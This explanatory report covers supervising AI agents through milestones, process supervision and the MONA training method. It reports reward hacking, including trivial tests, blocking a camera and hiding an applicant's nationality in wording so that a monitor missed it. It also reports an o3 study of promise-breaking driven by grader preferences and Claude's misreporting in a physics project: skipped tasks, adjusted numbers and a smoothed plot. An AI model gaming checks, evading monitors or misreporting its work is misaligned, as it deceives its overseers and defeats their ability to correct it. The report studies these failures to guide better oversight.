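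The random reviews would show what the AI reviewer misses. Over 40 similar tasks, experts would examine 80 randomly chosen stages. If the AI reviewer had passed 60 of them and experts found serious faults in nine of those 60, then about 15% of the stages it passes have serious faults, and the company should rely on it less.

This plan would probably still miss the time-zone mismatch, because the random draw would include both metering and invoicing only one time in 15. The company could spend three of the eight hours it saved on an end-to-end review of a few customers' bills.

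If a 400-hour task had twenty stages but still only four that always needed review, the same plan would again take 12 expert-hours, not counting time spent on flags and questions. But 14 stages would get no full human review, up from four.

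## Training models on human approval of intermediate steps

When a reviewer rejects the billing agent's refund code, the agent fixes it, but the underlying AI model stays the same and may repeat the mistake on the next task. The model's developer can also use reviewers' verdicts to train the model. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Experts spend time on the training reviews only once, and the trained model can then be used for all later tasks.

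### Rewarding the result or the steps

Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores each step. Suppose the billing agent makes two attempts at its invoicing code. An attempt earns an outcome score of 1 if all five sample invoices match finance's figures, and 0 otherwise.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Price plans | Reads them (approved) | Skips them (rejected) |
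| Calculation | Works out each charge from usage (approved) | Copies the five expected totals into the code (rejected) |
| Layout | Misplaces a decimal point on one invoice (rejected) | Prints every total correctly (approved) |
| Outcome score | 0 | 1 |

Outcome supervision would teach the model to copy the expected totals, and would discourage the correct calculation along with the misplaced decimal point. Process supervision would reward the calculation and, if the reviewer noticed the copying, penalize it.

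Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organization Ought, argued for supervising the process, partly because some tasks, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, have no outcome that developers could measure in time for training. They also feared that advanced systems would game outcome measures. They imagined an AI business adviser that learns to make decisions a human supervisor judges good in advance, instead of learning from whatever later raised profits. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky credited the idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano, who had already worked on a large experiment with books.

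### Summarizing books in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels without asking its human trainers to read them. The books averaged over 100,000 words. A program split each book into short passages, and the model summarized every passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people either wrote example summaries or chose the better of two written by the model. Choosing took a third as long as writing.

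Human reviewers judged each summary only against the text the model had used to write it. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so no reviewer had to read more than about 1,500 words of source text to judge a summary, however long the book was. Each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much if the reviewer had read the entire book.

The disadvantage was that people judging summaries at higher levels couldn't see mistakes made lower down. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand in a dance. The model had not seen the rest of the chapter and reported a marriage proposal. A person judging the next summary up would have had no reason to doubt it. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level because errors accumulated. About a fifth of the best model's summaries scored at least 5 out of 7, but on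 average they were much worse than human ones. Training on all levels worked no better than training on the opening part of each book.

The researchers discovered all this only by paying two people to read each of 40 new books. Dividing the task made training much cheaper, but someone still had to check the whole.

### Marking the steps of mathematics problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school mathematics. People marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labeled steps. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would judge a step. The main model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model.

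| What the main model learned from | How it selected a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
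| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision produced almost as many right answers but much worse reasoning. One solution gave the correct number of face masks a man used every two days, 12, but its explanation was that there were "2 days in a day."

However, the step labels added little. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from imitating human solutions and from using any reward model. Replacing the reward model trained on final answers with one trained on step labels reduced faulty reasoning only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference well within the disagreement between the human raters. The final-answer model's predictions matched people's step labels more often (85%) than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%).

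Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when a system manipulates users into reporting satisfaction. The researchers recommend outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision elsewhere.

### Cheaper step labels

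*PRO-Step* (2026) credits later work by Lightman and colleagues with first showing that checking steps individually improves mathematical reasoning. Other researchers then replaced the human labelers with automated methods. In one method, a model finishes the same solution many times from a given step. If seven of ten attempts succeed from step 4 but only two of ten from step 5, step 5 probably contains a mistake.

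Such labels require no expert time, but they measure how often a step leads to success, not whether a person would approve of it. Copying the expected invoice totals would therefore score very highly. Agents' steps are especially hard to label in any other way because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, there is often no clear right or wrong action.

Reward models that score individual steps have also proved less reliable than early results suggested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that they usually failed on problems harder than those in two standard benchmarks, and did worse than general models prompted to critique each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a reward model's scores can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws.

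For long coding tasks, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, avoided reward models by running the project's tests after every edit. If $p$ is the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed and $b$ is the share of working tests that it has broken, the state of the code scores

$$\Phi = p - 0.1 \cdot [b > 0] - 0.5b$$

where $[b > 0]$ is 1 if anything is broken and 0 otherwise. Each action earns a reward in proportion to the change in $\Phi$. An edit that fixes two of four failing tests but breaks one of 100 working ones raises the score from 0 to 0.395. Repairing the broken test adds 0.105. The total is 0.5, the same as for a clean fix, so the agent gains nothing by breaking code in order to repair it. The agent also earns a small reward for finding the relevant files.

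The trained model solved 63.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.4% after the same training without these milestone rewards, and needed an average of 82 turns instead of 116. This is good evidence that intermediate rewards can help, but the model was fairly weak, since the best one Cui and colleagues list solved 96%. The method also requires a full set of tests before work begins and involves no human approval.

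### How MONA separates approval from later results

Cui and colleagues passed part of each reward back to earlier actions. This is useful when the tests are sound, but it can teach the agent to cheat if the agent can influence the tests. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind designed a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), that prevents this. It targets multi-step reward hacks, in which two or more steps together earn a high score that none of them would earn alone.

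Ordinary RL trains the agent to choose each action for its effect on the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. MONA counts only the rewards for the current step. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and the task ends at step $T$, the two quantities are

$$\text{ordinary RL: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers useful.

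Suppose the billing agent writes tests for its pricing code and then writes the code. Thorough tests earn 0.8 from the overseer, and the code then earns 0.6 because it passes 60% of them. Trivial tests earn 0.5, but the code passes them all and earns 1. Ordinary RL adds the two rewards, so it favors the trivial tests, 1.5 to 1.4. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the overseer's score for the tests, 0.8 or 0.5, so it favors the thorough ones. Even if the overseer couldn't tell the two sets apart and gave both 0.8, MONA wouldn't favor the trivial tests.

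### What MONA prevented and what it cost

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

| Task | What ordinary RL taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that has to pass them | Write correct but trivial tests | Write better tests and code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decide without it |
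| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches, in a simple grid | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to describe the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this agent's decisions became much worse, but the MONA agent's did not.

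Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original researchers' released data that the agent in the camera task cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary RL. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

MONA agents earned less measured reward in the first two tasks. In the coding task, their programs nevertheless did better on separate tests that the agents couldn't influence. In the loan task, MONA reached about the highest score possible without using nationality. A more serious drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

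MONA's protection also depends on not basing approval on how the task turns out. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished each task, and the score it earned replaced the overseer's forecast. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its wording. The same problem could return if a developer waited for the billing service's system tests before scoring the architecture, or used step labels based on how often a solution succeeds.

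None of these experiments used human reviewers. Language models supplied the judgments in the first two tasks, which had only two steps each, and the researchers calculated the approval in the third. Heath replaced the calculated approval with a model that had learned to predict good behavior. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that rarely manages the task has little opportunity to cheat. The low success rate may be because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

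### The cost of using human reviewers

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as copying expected totals into the code. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. A 20-hour stage of the billing service is probably too large, because its reviewers skim most of the code. Smaller steps would be easier to judge but require more reviews.

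The expense could still be worthwhile if it were spread over enough tasks. People labeled 1,560 solutions for Uesato and colleagues. If a developer needed the same number of reviews and each took two hours, the reviews would require 3,120 expert-hours and cost $312,000 at the billing example's prices. If the improved model saved five expert-hours per task, the developer would recover that cost after 624 tasks. Nobody knows how many reviews training on such long tasks would take, and it could be far more than 1,560.

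### Whether training on approval teaches agents to please reviewers

Reviewers can reward only work that looks right to them. As an invented example, suppose they approve 80% of sound deliverables and 40% of flawed ones when the reports are plain, but 85% of flawed ones when the reports are polished. Training on these approvals would favor flawed work with a polished report over sound work with a plain one. Reviewers do miss flaws in plausible work. In the experiment on planning everyday tasks, most people trusted a currency exchange plan that could not succeed.

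MONA solves only part of this problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model of training, an agent has no incentive to influence the rewards for later steps but still has an incentive to influence approval of its current step. Training with MONA wouldn't encourage an agent to plant something in the architecture that would mislead the reviewer of the invoicing code, but it could still encourage the agent to write a misleading summary of the architecture. Outcome supervision has the same weakness whenever a person judges the outcome, so the objection is strongest where a reliable automatic test could replace the reviewer.

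Direct evidence shows that RL can make a model more responsive to whatever scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said the reverse.

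Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete the coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, where the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

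This makes the objection more plausible but doesn't settle it. The study covers one training run, with mostly short programming tasks and an automated grader. The researchers did not test a model trained on people's approval of intermediate steps, so the results can't show whether such training would make this behavior more or less common.

A developer who trains on approvals should therefore keep some tests and some reviewers' judgments out of training. If the approval rate in training rises from 70% to 90% but the work passes those tests no more often, the model has probably learned to win approval without doing better work.

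## Exploratory research, where milestones cannot be fixed in advance

Reviewers can approve a step, or write a test for it, only if they have some idea of what good work looks like. The billing company had a fairly clear idea, so it could list ten deliverables before the agent started. Research is harder to divide in advance because the result of one stage often determines what the next should be.

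Suppose the company asks an agent to find out why so many customers cancel. The company expects the answer to be price, so it sets three milestones: collect the records, identify the price rises that cause cancellations, and design a discount. At the second stage, the agent finds that customers who left had paid no more than those who stayed. That is progress, because the company no longer needs to spend money on a discount, but the agent has missed its milestone. It could still pass by dividing the customers into 20 groups and looking for one in which price seems to matter. If each group has an independent 5% chance of showing a false pattern, the agent has a 64% chance of finding at least one.

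The goal may also change. If the agent finds that most of the lost customers went out of business, the useful question becomes how to attract customers that will stay in business.

Early results can also be a poor guide to final value. Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol in early trials, and the company invested about $800 million in it. The drug would have passed every milestone review based on cholesterol, but a later trial found that it increased the risk of death.

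### Known risks and unknown ones

A team can prepare for some surprises but not others. *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) illustrates the difference with a company that moves earth for house builders in California. The company doesn't know how wet the soil will be, but it knows wet soil means more digging, so it can estimate the odds and plan for both cases. Occasionally it finds prehistoric ruins or a rare animal, which completely changes the job. Engineers call such surprises "unk-unks", short for unknown unknowns.

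In the formal model, the payoff $\Pi(\omega, A)$ depends on the state of the world $\omega$ and the team's plan $A$. The team can't consider every state separately, so it groups them into events, such as "dry soil". The grouping is adequate if any two states $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ in the same event give the same payoff under every plan:

$$\Pi(\omega_1, A) = \Pi(\omega_2, A)$$

"Dry soil" fails this test if ruins lie under some of it, because the same plan then has very different results in different places. The team can't work out the expected cost of an event it hasn't imagined. The earlier formula for the review interval has the same limitation, since it requires an error rate.

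Pich and colleagues describe three strategies. A team that knows its risks can follow a plan with prepared responses, as a French shipyard did when it built a cruise ship. A team that faces unknown unknowns has to learn, revising its understanding of the project and then its plan. If learning is too slow or the project is too complex to analyze, the team can make several attempts and keep the best.

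The scheme is a theory. Pich and colleagues acknowledge that it needs testing and that nobody has precise rules for choosing between the strategies. It still helps an owner decide which parts of a task can have fixed milestones. In the cancellation study, the agent could collect the records by a set date, but nobody could sensibly promise a discount.

### Why tolerating early failure encourages exploration

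Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models someone who works for two periods and can use a familiar method or try a new one. The familiar method succeeds with probability $p$. The new one succeeds with a lower probability $q$ at first, but if it works once, its estimated chance of working again rises to $s$, which is higher than $p$. If it fails, the person goes back to the familiar method. Trying the new method is worthwhile if

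$$q \geq \frac{p}{1 + (s - p)}$$

For example, suppose the familiar method works half the time. The new method is equally likely to be useless or to work 80% of the time, so $q$ is 40% and $s$ is 80%. The formula requires $q$ to be at least 38.5%, so the new method is barely worth trying. Trying it first gives an average of 1.02 successes over two periods, against 1 for the familiar method. Over ten periods the gap widens to 5.98 against 5, because the person has longer to use what the first attempt revealed.

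A gate after the first period would be misleading, since the new method fails 60% of the time at that point. Someone who expected to lose their job after one failure would choose the familiar method. Manso shows that the best pay scheme for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays for long-term success. Under this scheme, a person who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

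Exploratory work still needs review. In Manso's model, timely feedback is essential for exploration because people need to know whether the new method is working. The threat of ending the project discourages people from doing nothing, but it also pushes them toward conventional methods, so the best policy depends on which problem is worse.

Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory task that rewarded exploration. People whose pay rewarded later success without penalizing early failure explored more and performed better than people on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, only 60% of those on fixed wages and 40% of those on performance pay ended with the best business location. The task was short and the researchers knew its best answer, so it was much more clearly defined than real research.

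An AI agent's owner can make the same mistake by dropping every approach that fails its first test, even though the agent has no salary to protect.

### Scientists and novel products

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, both fund medical research. HHMI tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction, while NIH typically funds projects with aims set out in advance. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) found in *Incentives and Creativity* that HHMI scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists with NIH funding.

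However, HHMI chooses people it expects to do outstanding work, and researchers can match scientists only on what is in their records. If the selectors noticed promise that wasn't in the records, the HHMI group would have done better under either funder. The two funders also differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preset aims. A stronger test would draw the winners at random from a list of equally good finalists.

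Companies face a similar question with novel products. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, argue that strict gate criteria can stop a team from learning during a project and so harm products that are new to the market. This is plausible because a team that has committed to fixed criteria has a reason to ignore evidence that it should build something else. But companies may apply the strictest criteria to the projects they trust least, in which case novel products would do worse under strict gates even if the gates did no harm.

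Companies can also adapt their gates. In *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, 48.6% of the car-industry managers said their companies used a traditional stage-gate process, and companies that had modified theirs lost little novelty in their products. The survey measured novelty by how much new technology went into a product. Carmakers also usually know far more about their next product than scientists know about their next discovery.

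### Changing and ending projects at ARPA-E

The US energy research agency ARPA-E funds risky projects and supervises them closely. Its program directors, who serve three-year terms, pick projects and can overrule outside experts. About half of the projects funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded if the agency had ranked proposals by average review score, according to *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024).

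The directors then review progress every quarter. Slides by ARPA-E (2024) explain the ratings. A milestone is green when the team has met every requirement. It is yellow if the team will probably still meet it, or if it is unclear whether the team already has. A whole project is red if it is unlikely to reach its final targets or is far behind schedule. The agency's rating can differ from the team's.

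A missed milestone can lead to a change of plan instead of the end of a project. In *Know when to fold ’em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to show that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines. Staff extended projects and raised budgets more often than they shortened or cut them. They reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance, and were far more likely to end projects that had missed major milestones.

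Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results, such as papers, than projects of a similar final size that had not been cut. Staff may have correctly identified weak projects, or cutting a three-year plan to two years may harm a team more than planning for two years from the start. As with killed products, the data can't show how often staff stopped a good project. The analysis began as consulting work for a review of the agency and covers only its early years.

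That review, the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), concluded that this kind of supervision works only if the directors have the autonomy to change a plan quickly when results come in. The law also obliges them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. The review warned against some milestones, such as asking a team to attract investors before it has shown that its technology works.

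Evidence on the final outcomes of ARPA-E's funding is mixed. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* discusses a study in which startups funded by the agency patented more than similar companies but had no clear business advantage. ARPA-E objected that the study left out startups that grew from university research the agency had funded.

ARPA-E's experience supports using milestones when a project has a measurable target, even if nobody knows how to reach it. Its 2010 program on electricity storage required a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Teams could try any chemistry, and reviewers could still see whether the projected cost was falling. Such a target would be hard to set for a project that aimed to understand the brain.

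Managers may rarely stop weak projects unless they are required to. The Advanced Technology Program (ATP), a US government program that helped pay for companies' research, made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004. Of these projects, 77 ended early, including about 11 (14%) that ended for lack of technical progress. More than half of the 77 ended because of business changes, such as a new owner or strategy. The experiments on escalation of commitment suggest that some managers were too slow to stop projects, although perhaps nearly all the projects were progressing well.

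### Gates that test assumptions

An owner can keep gates but change the criteria for passing them. Instead of requiring a discount by a certain date, the company can list what must be true for the project to succeed and have the agent test those assumptions one at a time. This is the basis of discovery-driven planning. Pich and colleagues find similar advice in writing on venture capital, where investors put in a little money and continue only when a milestone has removed an important unknown.

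The order of the tests matters. In the cancellation study, the company might begin with these estimates:

| Assumption | Agent-hours to test | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Most customers who left are still in business | 5 | 30% |
| They left for a reason the company can change | 20 | 40% |
| A change would keep enough customers to pay for itself | 100 | 50% |

If any one of the assumptions is false, the project stops. When the assumptions are independent, testing takes the least time on average if it starts with the test that has the highest chance of ending the project per hour spent. The table lists the tests in that order, which takes an average of 61 agent-hours, compared with about 112 for the reverse order.

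If an assumption turns out to be false, the project ends early, and this should count as a good result for the agent. But the agent can't test an assumption that nobody has listed, so it should plan only its next few steps in detail and update the list of assumptions at each gate.

### Reviews that ask what was learned

For projects with many unknowns, Pich and colleagues recommend that managers look for new events, judge both the team's results and how well it worked, and explicitly evaluate what it has learned. Cooper, who created the stage-gate system, has moved toward a similar view. In an August 2026 article for PDMA, he and Xinjin Zhao argue that companies should now try to learn as fast as possible rather than make perfect investment decisions.

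A review like this is weak because anyone can claim to have learned something. To make the claim testable, the owner can have the agent write down its prediction before each experiment and have the harness save it where the agent can't edit it. If the agent gave price an 80% chance of being the main cause and then found no link, it has learned a lot, and its plan should change. If the plan stays the same, the reviewer should ask why.

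The earthmoving team in California met every week to decide whether to change its route or its target. These meetings also stopped people from passing off their own mistakes as surprises. A reviewer of an agent has to tell the two apart as well, because a negative result can mean that the idea was wrong or that the agent tested it badly. Before accepting an agent's finding that price doesn't affect cancellations, the reviewer could add an artificial link between the two to a copy of the data and check that the agent's method finds it.

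### Parallel attempts

NASA backed several designs for its lunar module in the 1960s, and some carmakers build complete prototypes of several concepts before choosing one. Agents make it much cheaper to try several approaches. If one attempt has a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. At the prices in the billing example, five 20-hour attempts cost $1,000.

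If the same model makes all the attempts, they may not be independent, because every copy might start from the same wrong assumption. Someone also has to decide which attempt is best, and reviewing all five would take ten expert-hours at two hours each. With a reliable automatic test, an expert would need to review only the winner. But the best score among many attempts may be partly luck, so the winner should also have to pass a new test that wasn't used to select it.

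### Supervising Claude through a physics paper

*Vibe physics*, by the Harvard physics professor Schwartz, criticizes some early "AI scientist" systems for running hundreds or thousands of trials and then declaring the best one interesting. Schwartz instead guided Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a single calculation in December 2025.

Physicists use a number called the C-parameter to summarize the pattern of debris from electron-positron collisions. The project was to correct the prediction at one point in the C-parameter's distribution where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz gave Claude only text instructions and never edited the files directly.

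Claude, GPT and Gemini each proposed a plan, and Schwartz had the models merge these into 102 tasks in seven stages, from the geometry of the collision to the final documentation. Claude summarized each task and stage, looked up earlier summaries, and revised the plan as it learned. Its first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. By the end of the third day it had a 20-page draft, which soon looked professional.

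Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had adjusted numbers to make its plots match instead of looking for the errors. Several mistakes had already passed some kind of check.

| Error | What it had passed |
|---|---|
| Claude skipped 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage | Claude's own statement that it was ready for the second |
| It left a large source of uncertainty out of a plot and smoothed the curve | A first look at the plot, which seemed excellent |
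| It copied the central formula from a different physical system | The later stages, and Schwartz's first reading |
| It left terms out of some calculations | Checks by GPT and Gemini, which missed the same terms |

The error in the central formula was the most serious, because every later result depended on it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the formula was wrong, then told Claude in two sentences which part to derive again, and Claude fixed it. Finding the error took most of the time, so a faster agent would not have saved Schwartz much.

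The most efficient checks tested conditions that any correct answer must meet. For example, a prediction must not depend on an arbitrary scale introduced during the calculation, and in simple cases it must agree with known results. Claude didn't think of these tests, but once Schwartz named them, it ran each in about five minutes, and each exposed bugs. Research can therefore have firm exit criteria even when nobody knows the answer. If Schwartz had required such tests at the end of each stage, Claude might have found some of the bugs before building on them.

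A plot that agreed with a simulation was a weaker criterion, because Claude could meet it by changing the plot. Claude also tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz had to keep asking it to check until it found nothing new.

Supervision took about 50 to 60 hours over 270 sessions and 110 drafts, or roughly 12 minutes a session. Schwartz estimates that the same paper would have taken three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student. By that estimate, expert time fell by about 90%. But the staged summaries didn't replace detailed reading, because Schwartz decided in the end to check every step.

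Schwartz's account, which Anthropic published on its website, covers only one project, and Schwartz estimated the time saved without a comparison. Schwartz also deliberately chose a problem with a clear goal and a known method, the kind a supervisor gives a second-year student, and was confident of solving it alone. The account is therefore better evidence about reviewing difficult technical work than about open exploration. Schwartz thought that models still lacked the judgment to tell which directions were promising, which is what reviewers have to decide at a gate in exploratory work.

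Models have improved greatly since then. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a model it released in November 2026 solved two open problems in black hole physics. Newer models may well make fewer of the errors that Schwartz found, but it would be hard to confirm this from their summaries alone.

### When a program can check the proof

In mathematics, reviewers can have a program check an agent's finished proof instead of reviewing how the agent reached it. A proof assistant such as Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a short list of accepted rules. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter how many dead ends the agent tried, how often it changed its plan or whether its progress reports were honest.

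A person still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because the program checks only what the agent wrote. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right may mean something else. An agent could also prove a statement that is true only because the objects it describes don't exist, which would be useless. The reviewer should also check that the agent hasn't added an axiom of its own, and Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on.

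This is close to ideal for saving expert time. If the statement and definitions fill 50 lines, the expert reads 50 lines whether the proof has 500 lines or 50,000. The expert has more to read only when the agent needs new definitions to state its result.

Most research doesn't end in a proof. Schwartz describes theoretical physics as depending less on formal proof than on intuition and the choice of approximations. A proof assistant could check the algebra that follows from a formula, but it could not have caught Claude's most serious mistake, which was using a formula that described the wrong physical system.

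Machine checking also works only on finished proofs. If an agent has spent 200 hours on a conjecture without proving it, the proof checker can confirm any smaller results the agent has proved along the way, but not whether they are leading to a proof of the conjecture. A person still has to decide whether to pay for another 200 hours.
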